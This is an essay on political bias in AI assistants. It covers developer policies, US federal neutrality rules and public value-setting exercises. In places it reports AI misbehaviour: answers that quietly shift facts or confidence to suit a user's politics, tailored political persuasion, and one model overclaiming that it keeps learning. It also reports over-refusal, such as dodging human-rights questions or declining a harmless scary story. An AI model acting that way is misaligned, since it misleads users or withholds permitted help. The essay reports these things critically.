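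Adapting answers to each user's politics can please users individually and still damage trust in the assistant, because people compare answers. Suppose a conservative posts a reply from ChatGPT that favors her side. Liberals who see it have a reason to think ChatGPT is conservative. If they then post replies that favor their own side, both groups have a reason to think ChatGPT tells people what they want to hear.

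The Berkeley scores give a rough idea of when this would outweigh the private benefit. Average approval was 0.745 for answers on a person's own side and 0.475 for answers on the opposite side. If a share *q* of the answers a person sees were written for the other side, their average approval would be

0.745 − 0.27 × *q*

Balanced answers averaged 0.685. Adapting would therefore become less popular than balance once *q* exceeded 0.06 / 0.27, or about 22%. Most people probably see a much smaller share of other people's chats. But a widely shared screenshot may provoke a stronger reaction than an answer in a survey, so the true threshold could be lower.

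Approval scores also don't measure the harm done when an assistant varies its answers by user. If it expresses more confidence in vaccine safety to one neighbour than to another, the two neighbours can't use it to settle an argument. Both may trust the assistant, but they no longer share a source of information.

Some adaptation to the user is harmless. A voter who says she cares most about the cost of living should get an answer that focuses on that. A developer can let users' stated interests decide which facts come first while keeping the assistant's confidence in those facts the same for everyone. To test this, the developer can ask the same question from accounts with different political histories and compare which facts the answers include and how firmly they are stated.

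### Taking a side openly

Alternatively, the assistant could tell everyone which side it takes. This is more honest than hidden adaptation, and some people like it. One participant in the Berkeley study praised Grok for giving its view on gun control "without trying to sugar-coat it".

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings and where they might come from. If people could choose between many openly biased assistants, the market as a whole might offer the balance that no single product did, as a range of newspapers can. For now, that market doesn't exist, because most models lean the same way and few developers publish their models' leanings.

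Taking a side clearly hurts a single assistant, since such answers scored below 0.50 with people on the other side. Support from people who agree may not make up for the loss, since organisations that endorsed a candidate in experiments by Clark and colleagues lost support even among that candidate's supporters. Fisher and colleagues warn that a biased model can influence people who know about the bias.

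The label may also be wrong, as Gab's description of Arya seems to be. A developer can detect this by comparing the label with the results of tests for slant. An audience drawn mostly from one party is a sign that the policy alienates people. That might not matter to a campaign group that runs an assistant for its own members, but it would matter a great deal to a government website.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

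OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI summarised earlier editions as telling the model not to steer users with an agenda and to default to objectivity. Those editions also told it to fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". In March, OpenAI said it did not want to be "adjudicating morality" through its models.

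In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, so the earlier approach to contested topics is probably still a good guide. Under that approach, the assistant is objective by default and writes one-sided pieces on request. Operators and users can override many of the Spec's guidelines.

The guidance on context may be the change most relevant to politics. The new edition explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what users want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the model should avoid overgeneralising from this information and should work it in silently or naturally when it can. This is sensible for restaurant recommendations, but on a contested topic, silent use of someone's history could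 produce the kind of hidden slant the Princeton researchers found.

Their audit began only two days after OpenAI published the new edition, so it probably provides little evidence about the effect of the new guidance. The Spec also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI could build on that with a rule that a user's history must not alter the facts in an answer about politics, or how confidently the model states them.

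Anthropic relies less on rules that prescribe actions. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, and has final authority over its other guidance. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The company can add guidelines on particular issues, as long as they don't conflict with it.

Anthropic shapes how Claude handles politics partly through training and system prompts. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unproven political claims and not to sound conservative or liberal. Anthropic rewards answers it considers neutral, which can include a line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder sees this as adjusting to current political demands in the United States. A liberal who already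 suspects that AI companies are courting Trump might agree, while a conservative might call it an overdue correction.

The two companies therefore have similar aims for contested topics, but OpenAI's rules are easier for outsiders to test. Anyone can send the model requests from across the opinion spectrum and see whether it fulfils them. A description of good character is harder to check, though it may help a model with questions that no rule covers.

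Under either approach, a model may fall short of its written aim. In the Berkeley study, the gap in approval was 0.12 for GPT's default answers and 0.06 for Claude's, though the study used models from before OpenAI's latest edition. A company's own rules may also not reassure someone who thinks the company serves the other side, which is one reason to involve the public in writing them.

### Questions that mix facts with values

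The Berkeley researchers chose issues that depend mainly on values, but many real questions also contain factual claims, some of them settled. A model that balances everything can treat those settled claims as open. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time, although they thought it should answer directly. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced these models, but newer ones could make the same mistake.

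Mowshowitz's earlier review, *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, argued for separating empirical claims from value judgements instead of vaguely presenting both sides. A developer could turn that into a rule with four steps:

1. Separate the claims that evidence can settle from the judgements that depend on values.
2. State the well-supported facts plainly and with the same confidence to every user, even when they are awkward for one side.
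3. Where the evidence is uncertain, explain what is uncertain.
4. Give the best case for each main position on the values, and leave the verdict to the user.

For example, one Reddit question in the Berkeley study was, "Wouldn't a pollution tax be the best option to mitigate climate change?" Evidence can settle whether human activity is warming the climate and show whether companies emit less when emissions cost them more. It is less certain how much a particular tax would reduce emissions or how it would affect jobs. The word "best" also raises questions of value, such as how much people should pay now to protect later generations and who should pay.

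An answer that followed the rule might read:

> Human activity is warming the climate, and a tax on emissions gives companies a reason to cut them. How much they would cut depends on the tax rate, the exemptions and whether production moves abroad. Supporters think polluters should pay for the harm they cause, and that companies can find cheaper ways to cut emissions than regulators can. Opponents think the tax would fall hardest on people who drive long distances or heat old houses, and they don't want the government to have more control over energy. Some would rather subsidise clean technology. Which option is best depends partly on how you weigh costs today against risks later, and on who you think should bear them.

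Someone who doesn't believe that human activity is warming the climate may dislike this answer from the first sentence. The developer should accept that loss of approval, because removing the sentence for sceptics would mean adapting the facts to the user. The developer can still ask people on both sides whether the answer presents their arguments well, and rewrite any argument that its supporters don't recognise.

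To check that the model follows the rule, the developer could ask an opposing version of the question, such as "Isn't a carbon tax just a way to make families poorer?" The reply should cover household costs in more detail, including whether the government could return the revenue to families. But it should make the same claims about the causes of warming, with the same confidence.

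## Government neutrality rules and whom they reassure

Developers write their own rules for contested topics, but the US government has added rules for the models it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). He was mainly addressing people who already believed the left had captured AI assistants.

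### What the order requires

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and indicate uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

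DEI is the only ideology the order names, and the order defines it broadly. The definition includes distorting facts about race or sex, which few people would defend. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and Americans argue about. The order leaves unclear whether a model incorporates a concept by explaining it or only by assuming it is correct.

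Suppose someone asks why Black Americans make up a larger share of prisoners than of the population, and the model lists discrimination among several possible causes. One official could approve this answer as truthful, while another could reject it as DEI.

The order's examples of biased AI also come from one side. They include Gemini's historical images and a model that wouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Grok had praised Hitler earlier that month, but the order doesn't mention it.

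The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public. It lets vendors disclose ideological judgements by sharing system prompts, specifications or test results, usually without revealing the model's weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, an agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

### What agencies ask vendors to disclose

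In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, explained how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, often with details of training, risks and test scores
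- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can also ask for the vendor's bias tests and methods, such as paired prompts on political topics. It can ask about system prompts, content filters and changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. OMB suggests that models serving the public may need this closer examination.

The OMB guidance lets each agency decide whether to ask vendors for political bias tests, so an agency could buy a model without seeing one. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates the requirement when it reports that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias.

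Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to change those contracts only where practicable, though they should do so before extending them. The guidance also doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors tell them, so a suspicious citizen may never see it. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

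### How the wording changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), mentioned DEI, as the order had. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a June draft that removed the reference but made the contractor's duty stricter. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports a much milder final version.

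| | March draft | June draft | Final clause, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the principles | Ensure that it does | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology named | DEI | None | None |
| Government's own tests of the model | Yes, with no duty to disclose them | Yes, with disclosure only if it penalises a contractor for bias | Yes |
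| Contractor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Up to a limit set in advance | Up to 25% of the affected order |

Contractors had objected that they couldn't guarantee the neutrality of models they didn't control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause also dropped a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

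The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political abuse than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

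The Pentagon has kept closer to the order than GSA has. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, it issued templates for enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles and told its buyers that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Its branches can adapt the templates to each purchase. A company selling the same model to both agencies may therefore have to promise neutrality to the Pentagon but only reasonable efforts towards objectivity to GSA.

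These contract terms are too new to have much of a record. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

The government has already had trouble making its own assistant, on America.gov, look neutral. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, shared the assistant's statement that Biden had won in 2020 and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". After the assistant began declining to tell some users who had won, the White House said only that it would keep updating the site with accurate information, The Straits Times reported. The administration could have eased some of the suspicion by publishing the site's system prompt, the kind of disclosure the order accepts from vendors.

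### Pressure outside procurement

Officials have also challenged what assistants tell the public. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded information from 16 technology companies about whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in AI products. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls these demands subpoenas, which, unlike ordinary committee letters, would legally oblige the companies to respond.

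That July, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to object to how their chatbots had answered a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to a press release quoted by Reason, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last despite his moving the US embassy to Jerusalem and signing the Abraham Accords. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* indicates that the chatbots had cited Trump's use of the word "shylock" and his links to the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

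Jordan suspected that the government had made companies restrict their models, while Bailey objected that the models had been free to criticise the president. Bailey threatened to treat the answers as deceptive business practices and demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a curated response. Adi Robertson of The Verge, quoted in Platformer, thought the demand could cover almost every record of how a company trains a model. Bailey had not written to xAI, although its chatbot Grok had just called itself "MechaHitler".

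Bailey's best argument concerned advertising. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the Missouri Attorney General asked whether companies had trained chatbots to distort history while promoting them as neutral. If a company promised neutrality and secretly trained its model to favour one party, a consumer protection case would be reasonable. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism depends on how someone weighs a decision about an embassy against a slur, so an unwelcome ranking is poor evidence of fraud.

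Some other governments have gone further than the American order, which covers only what the government buys. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require assistants offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In India in 2024, a minister accused Google of breaking the law after Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The government then told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped that demand about two weeks later. As in Missouri, officials acted when a chatbot criticised their own side's leader.

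### The case for neutrality rules

A government has good reason to avoid slanted tools. People who dislike ChatGPT's politics can switch to Claude, but they can't choose another agency to provide their Medicare. Taxpayers of every party also pay for the tool. A liberal could support the rule for the same reason as a conservative, since a future administration could use it to reject a version of Grok that consults Musk's posts.

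Another advantage of disclosure is that it doesn't require anyone to agree on what "neutral" means. If a company reveals its system prompt and test results, critics from each side can apply their own standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both published bias tests within four months of the order. They may have had other reasons, but the prospect of government buyers asking for such tests probably contributed.

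Critics can reply that this advantage depends on who sees the material. Under the guidance, vendors and agencies could keep much of it to themselves, and the companies design their own tests. Brookings complains that outsiders can't tell how OpenAI and Anthropic developed their tests or whether a model could game them. It recommends a shared standard that third parties could use, which would fix a defect in the current rules while keeping disclosure.

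### Why the rules may move suspicion to the other side

A more basic objection is that the party in power decides what counts as bias. Biden warned in his order on AI that irresponsible use could worsen inequality and discrimination, as another Brookings article points out, while Trump called Biden's focus on equity "toxic". A developer that adjusted a model to avoid racial stereotypes might therefore have satisfied Biden's administration and alarmed Trump's. A Democrat who reads the 2025 order has reason to suspect that companies will now tilt their models to please Trump.

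The rules' defenders can fairly reply that the principles apply equally to both sides, apart from a reference to DEI that GSA has removed. Of the mainstream assistants Brookings tested after the order, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right, and ChatGPT still leaned left in June 2026.

This answer is stronger against a charge of actual capture than against perceived capture. In the Leiden experiment, Democrats became less open to ChatGPT's arguments after reading about Altman's ties to Trump, although the chatbot's instructions were the same for everyone. A Democrat could react the same way to news of the order even if no company changed its AI's answers.

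The free-speech objection is weaker against procurement than against Missouri's letters. Governments routinely specify what they want to buy, and a company can supply them with a separate version, as xAI did for businesses. The risk grows if a company finds it easier to change the model for everyone, or if officials threaten its other business, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

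Missouri used a legal threat to influence answers to private citizens, a kind of informal pressure that lawyers call jawboning. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the National Rifle Association after a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Missouri likewise couldn't threaten a consumer protection case to change how companies' products rank Trump.

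Missouri had sued the federal government for pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court rejected that suit because the plaintiffs couldn't show they had been harmed. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the think tank the Future of Free Speech, argue that Bailey appeared to be doing what he had accused the Biden administration of doing.

A company may give in even if it would win in court. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that "the formal rule doesn't matter" when companies have political incentives to appease officials. The demands can also turn up embarrassing emails. None of the companies publicly defended its right to free expression when Bailey's letters came out. Their silence gave liberals another reason for suspicion, though it doesn't show that the companies changed their models.

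### Whether trust rose or fell

To find out whether the order reassured conservatives, researchers would need to know how many conservatives thought assistants served the left shortly before and after July 2025. Pew's surveys don't include that question. Brookings warns that pressure to make chatbots more conservative would undermine trust, but this is a prediction, and its quizzes measured models' answers rather than users' beliefs.

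Between August 2024 and February 2026, Republicans gained confidence in AI companies and Democrats lost it. This is consistent with the order reassuring Republicans and alarming Democrats. But during that period Trump also won an election and technology executives publicly courted him, and either could have produced the same pattern without the order.

The timing suggests that the order wasn't the main cause of the partisan shift in trust in government regulation. In March 2025, four months before Trump signed it, Republicans already trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did, so the parties had probably swapped places by then. The order may have widened the gap, but it can't have caused the reversal.

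The contract terms can't explain much of the trend either. When Pew ran its February 2026 survey, agencies still had a month to update their procurement policies, and GSA had not issued its first draft. If the order had affected public trust by then, it probably did so through news of the announcement rather than changes in the assistants people used.

The announcement may also not have reassured many conservatives. It presented AI bias as a serious problem, and in the Leiden experiment a warning about partisan bias made people more suspicious. Clark and colleagues found that promises to keep politics out of an organisation's work did little to restore trust. Vance was still accusing developers of imposing progressive views 16 months after the order, so a conservative who trusts him could easily conclude that the rule had failed.

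A survey experiment could separate the effect of a neutrality rule from the effect of who wrote it. Researchers could show three groups the same answers from an AI assistant. They would tell the first group that the assistant had passed a federal neutrality test written by the Trump administration, tell the second that Democratic and Republican appointees had written the test together, and tell the third nothing about a test. If, compared with the third group, Republicans in the first trusted the assistant more and Democrats trusted it less, but members of both parties in the second trusted it more, then who wrote the test would matter at least as much as the promise of neutrality.

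## How a public value-setting process is run

A developer can involve the public in writing an assistant's rules, a practice called participatory value-setting. One well-documented example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco non-profit, ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small experimental model on the resulting rules. The organisers published the choices they made at each step, including some they came to doubt.

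### Whom to recruit

The organisers first had to decide whose values the chatbot should follow. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) lists options they rejected, such as advertising on social media, asking their own contacts, or starting with groups like Black in AI and letting members bring in others. They chose a sample of US adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and region, and ended up with 1,002 people. The survey company's tools couldn't match the sample on race, according to the paper. The organisers didn't match it on party, religion or trust in institutions either, so it could have contained too few conservatives or distrustful people without anyone noticing.

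People could take part only if they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this screen, many submissions were confused or off topic. The screen probably kept out people who avoid the news or take no interest in AI, and such people may be common in some distrustful communities. Huang and colleagues thought it would do little harm because 58% of Americans already knew of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it with friends or family. Huang and colleagues recommend explaining the technology first to communities with little experience of AI.

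As with raters of slant, a national sample includes too few people from any small community. If a group makes up 2% of the population, only about 20 of the 1,000 participants will belong to it.

### What to ask

The organisers invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an open-source platform where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

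The organisers supplied 21 example statements to show what a useful rule looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Some would appeal to opposite sides, such as a rule that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and a rule that it should protect free speech even when the content was offensive.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person. The organisers report 34 per person, but that appears to be the number of votes per statement. CIP alone then moderated the statements, using criteria the two organisations had agreed beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, as well as requests that training on a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

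Someone who suspects the organisers will probably look first at the data clean-up. Anthropic published the data from before and after this step, so a critic can check what was removed. A developer could go further and have moderators from each political side approve every removal.

The form of the question also matters. Two people can both vote for a chatbot that gives "balanced" information and then disagree about whether its answer on abortion is balanced. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest showing participants examples of the model's behaviour. They would also like participants to discuss the rules, whereas in 2023 each person voted alone, without any discussion.

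### How to combine the answers

The simplest method is to adopt whatever a majority supports, but then a large group can outvote a small one every time. Polis instead uses a score that rewards agreement across groups.

The software first places people on a map so that those who voted alike are close together. It then tries dividing them into two, three, four or five groups and keeps the division that fits best. In Collective Constitutional AI, it found two groups. The groups are based only on votes, so they need not match political parties.

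Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, in *Polis*, give the formula for the score, which they call group-aware consensus. Let *a* be the number of people in a group who agreed with a statement, and *v* the number who voted on it. For two groups, the score is

(*a*₁ + 1)/(*v*₁ + 2) × (*a*₂ + 1)/(*v*₂ + 2)

The table compares two rules in a case where each group has 100 voters.

| | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Total | Score |
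|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 95 | 30 | 125 | 96/102 × 31/102 = 0.29 |
| Rule B | 60 | 60 | 120 | 61/102 × 61/102 = 0.36 |

Rule B wins although fewer people support it, because Rule A has little support in the second group. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of early votes from counting too much. If three people in a group have voted and all agreed, the formula gives that group 4/5 instead of 1. A "pass" counts as a vote without agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a "disagree".

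Polis had already helped people find common ground on a divisive subject. In 2015 facilitators in Taiwan used it to consult the public about whether Uber should be legal. After they removed unsuitable comments and people who had barely voted, 1,238 participants remained, split into supporters and opponents of Uber. Both groups wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance. Unlike the American process, the Taiwanese one also included face-to-face talks after the online vote.

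The score gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose all 950 members of one group back a rule, but only 10 of the 50 members of the other do. The score is 951/952 × 11/52 = 0.21, even though 96% of people support the rule. Equal weighting protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but it does little for a community too small or too divided to form its own group. If 20 people in a group of 500 reject a rule that the other 480 support, their group's factor in the score is still 0.96.

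The score also doesn't measure how much people care. In one of several public-input experiments OpenAI had funded earlier, participants spread voting tokens across statements to show how strongly they felt. This method could help a community that has one overriding concern and is indifferent to the rest.

In Collective Constitutional AI, scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues also measured how divided people were on each statement, as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, the value for a statement that 80% agreed with, 5% disagreed with and 15% passed on. They take this as a hint that public participation could overcome partisan divides. But many of the statements were calls for qualities that hardly anyone opposes, such as honesty and kindness. Agreement on those is weak evidence that people would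 agree on how a chatbot should discuss immigration.

### How to turn votes into rules

The organisers then kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements, to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the minimum score at 0.723, so a rule with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72.

They matched the length because they weren't sure training would work with a very different document. This was a reasonable engineering decision, but it wasn't based on what the public wanted, and a longer list would have included more disputed rules.

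Chance also affected which rules passed the cut-off. With 38,252 votes on 275 statements, the average statement received at most 139 votes, or about 70 per group if the groups were equal in size. The 95% margin of error for a rule at the cut-off would then be about 0.10 either way. Some rules just below the cut-off might have passed with a different thousand people.

The organisers also merged similar statements, for example reducing ten requests for objectivity or balance to four. Anthropic was unsure about this choice because keeping the repetitions might have represented majority opinion better. Staff then reworded each statement as a training instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

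Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles beside the 58 in the company's own constitution. About half the ideas overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, showing all sides and helping people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behaviour to follow, while Anthropic's more often described bad behaviour to avoid. Some of Anthropic's rules had no close match in the public version, such as preferring answers suitable for children and avoiding any appearance of medical authority.

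Some statements failed because few people in either group liked them. They included proposals that AI should have emotions, that it should be an ordained minister, and that developers should not train it on the principles of DEI. Two years later, the federal order against "woke AI" singled out DEI. A conservative who supported the order might take the DEI proposal's failure as evidence that the sample was biased, though the proposal may just have been unpopular in 2023 or badly worded.

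Progressive proposals failed too. The constitution has no rule about putting marginalised communities first or correcting historical injustices. It also omits the organisers' statement on free speech. The organisers had labelled eight of the starting statements potentially controversial, and only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final text.

Anthropic gives two examples of statements that divided the groups, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic describes both as public statements, but Huang and colleagues' appendix shows that the organisers wrote them, and so introduced the best-known disagreement in the exercise.

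The score therefore filters out contested rules. This makes the final document easy for both groups to accept, but leaves the developer without instructions on the questions that cause the most suspicion.

### How to train on the rules

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. During training, a grader model compared pairs of answers and picked the answer that better fitted a given principle. Neither the public nor the organisers decided how to resolve conflicts between principles, so that was left to the model.

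The training was harder than Anthropic had expected. Early versions answered "hey" by apologising for their harmful previous responses, because the training had rewarded harmlessness too heavily. The team also reused the test questions from its normal training, though some had little to do with the public's principles, and later said this was probably a mistake. Anthropic doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so an outside group that wrote its own constitution would probably depend on a developer's engineers.

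The table shows how the two finished models compared.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 (± 9.1) | 8 (± 9.2) |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 (± 8.9) | 22 (± 8.9) |

The human ratings use the same kind of scale as chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. This difference in harmlessness is small, and Huang and colleagues describe it as barely significant, whereas Anthropic's post says there was no significant difference.

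The model with the public's constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine dimensions the researchers tested, including race, religion and disability. CIP called the experiment "a success".

Training on the public's rules made no measurable difference to political leaning, however. The researchers gave both models questions from Pew's surveys and compared the answers with those of Americans across the political spectrum. Both models were slightly but significantly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The model trained on the public's rules was also 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Since the models differed only in their constitutions, the lean probably came from something they shared, such as the original training text. A developer can therefore run a fair process and still end up with a slanted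 assistant, so it would need to test for slant afterwards.

The public's rules changed some answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on those rules answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model answered that it had no view on controversial claims. When asked about climate change, the model trained on the public's rules gave the scientific consensus, and the other again declined to judge.

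Some of the public's rules also had effects that the people who voted for them may not have wanted. The public had asked for a chatbot that learned from its mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to be continuously improving, while the other model correctly said that it couldn't learn from new information. The public's model also refused to tell a scary story, apparently because one principle favored the "least scary" response. The researchers chose prompts that would bring out differences, so such answers may have been rare, but they show why participants should see what a rule does before the developer adopts it.

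### What OpenAI asked in 2025

OpenAI began its process with examples instead of rules, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, judged answers to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, it should be judged against the 50% agreement that random rankings would produce. The model had also learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec.

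Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. A researcher read people's explanations and drafted a rule, and separately, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and kept those that improved its agreement with the participants. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as hints of suicidal intent, but could not have handled a much larger survey. OpenAI admits that relying heavily on automation may weaken the process's legitimacy, because people find the automated steps harder to understand.

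One change OpenAI adopted clarified the Model Spec's rules on political persuasion. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive content, and the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) makes clear that this includes writing for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign. The assistant may write a speech for a candidate, but it must not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

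OpenAI turned down two other requests, according to summaries by OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025):

- Many participants wanted the assistant to tailor political content to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a huge scale.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already expressed interest in allowing it, but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

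OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored persuasion is easy to defend, because a participant who sees one persuasive letter can't see the effect of ten million. The Spec gives the example of a father who tells the assistant how he plans to vote and asks it to change his mind. If the assistant used his personal details to persuade him, anyone could get the same material by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. But the case also shows how the company's role differs from the public's, since OpenAI accepted a clarification of its existing policy but rejected a change to it.

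### Who has the last word

None of these exercises bound the developer. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers promised to train an experimental model on the results, and did so, but they did not promise to change Claude, which kept a constitution written by Anthropic's employees. In 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to that constitution. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026), a talk given at Yale Law School in March 2026, the speaker described himself as an Anthropic employee who had helped write the current constitution.

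OpenAI said in March 2026 that anyone at the company could propose changes to its Model Spec and that a broad group from across its departments approved the final version. The company treats public input as one source of feedback, alongside problems its staff discover and new products that need rules.

In the community forums that Meta has run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants read background material, talk in small groups and question experts before giving their opinions. Meta still decides what to do with those opinions. Companies have less control over Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI run by the Collective Intelligence Project, but the project has no power to make a developer act on the results.

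Developers have reasons to keep a veto. They are legally responsible for their products, and participants may approve a rule that is dangerous or that makes the model say false things. A single vote is also a weak basis for a permanent rule, because many of the teams that OpenAI funded found that opinion shifted often, sometimes from one day to the next.

If the company can veto any result of a consultation, someone who already thinks it is captured may assume that it will keep only the results it likes. Abiri criticizes Meta's Oversight Board for not justifying Meta's having the power in the first place, and the same criticism applies to a consultation that a company designs, interprets and can ignore.

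A developer could limit its veto without giving it up. Before the vote, it could publish the score a rule needs to pass and the only grounds on which it may refuse one, such as law, safety or technical feasibility. Afterwards, it could give its reason for each refusal and ask an outside body to check that the reason was on the list. It could also show participants the final wording, with sample answers, and let them reject it. OpenAI explained its two main refusals, but only after seeing the results, and it did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

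## Whether public participation wins over the distrustful

A conservative who thinks progressives control ChatGPT might trust it more after learning that a thousand ordinary people helped write its rules, or she might ask who picked those people.

Public participation can succeed in three ways that are easy to confuse: it can produce a better model, please the people who take part, or persuade people who took no part and distrust the organiser to accept the result. Only the third addresses the charge of capture, because nearly everyone who uses an assistant takes no part in any consultation about it. A consultation of 1,000 people would include roughly one in 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

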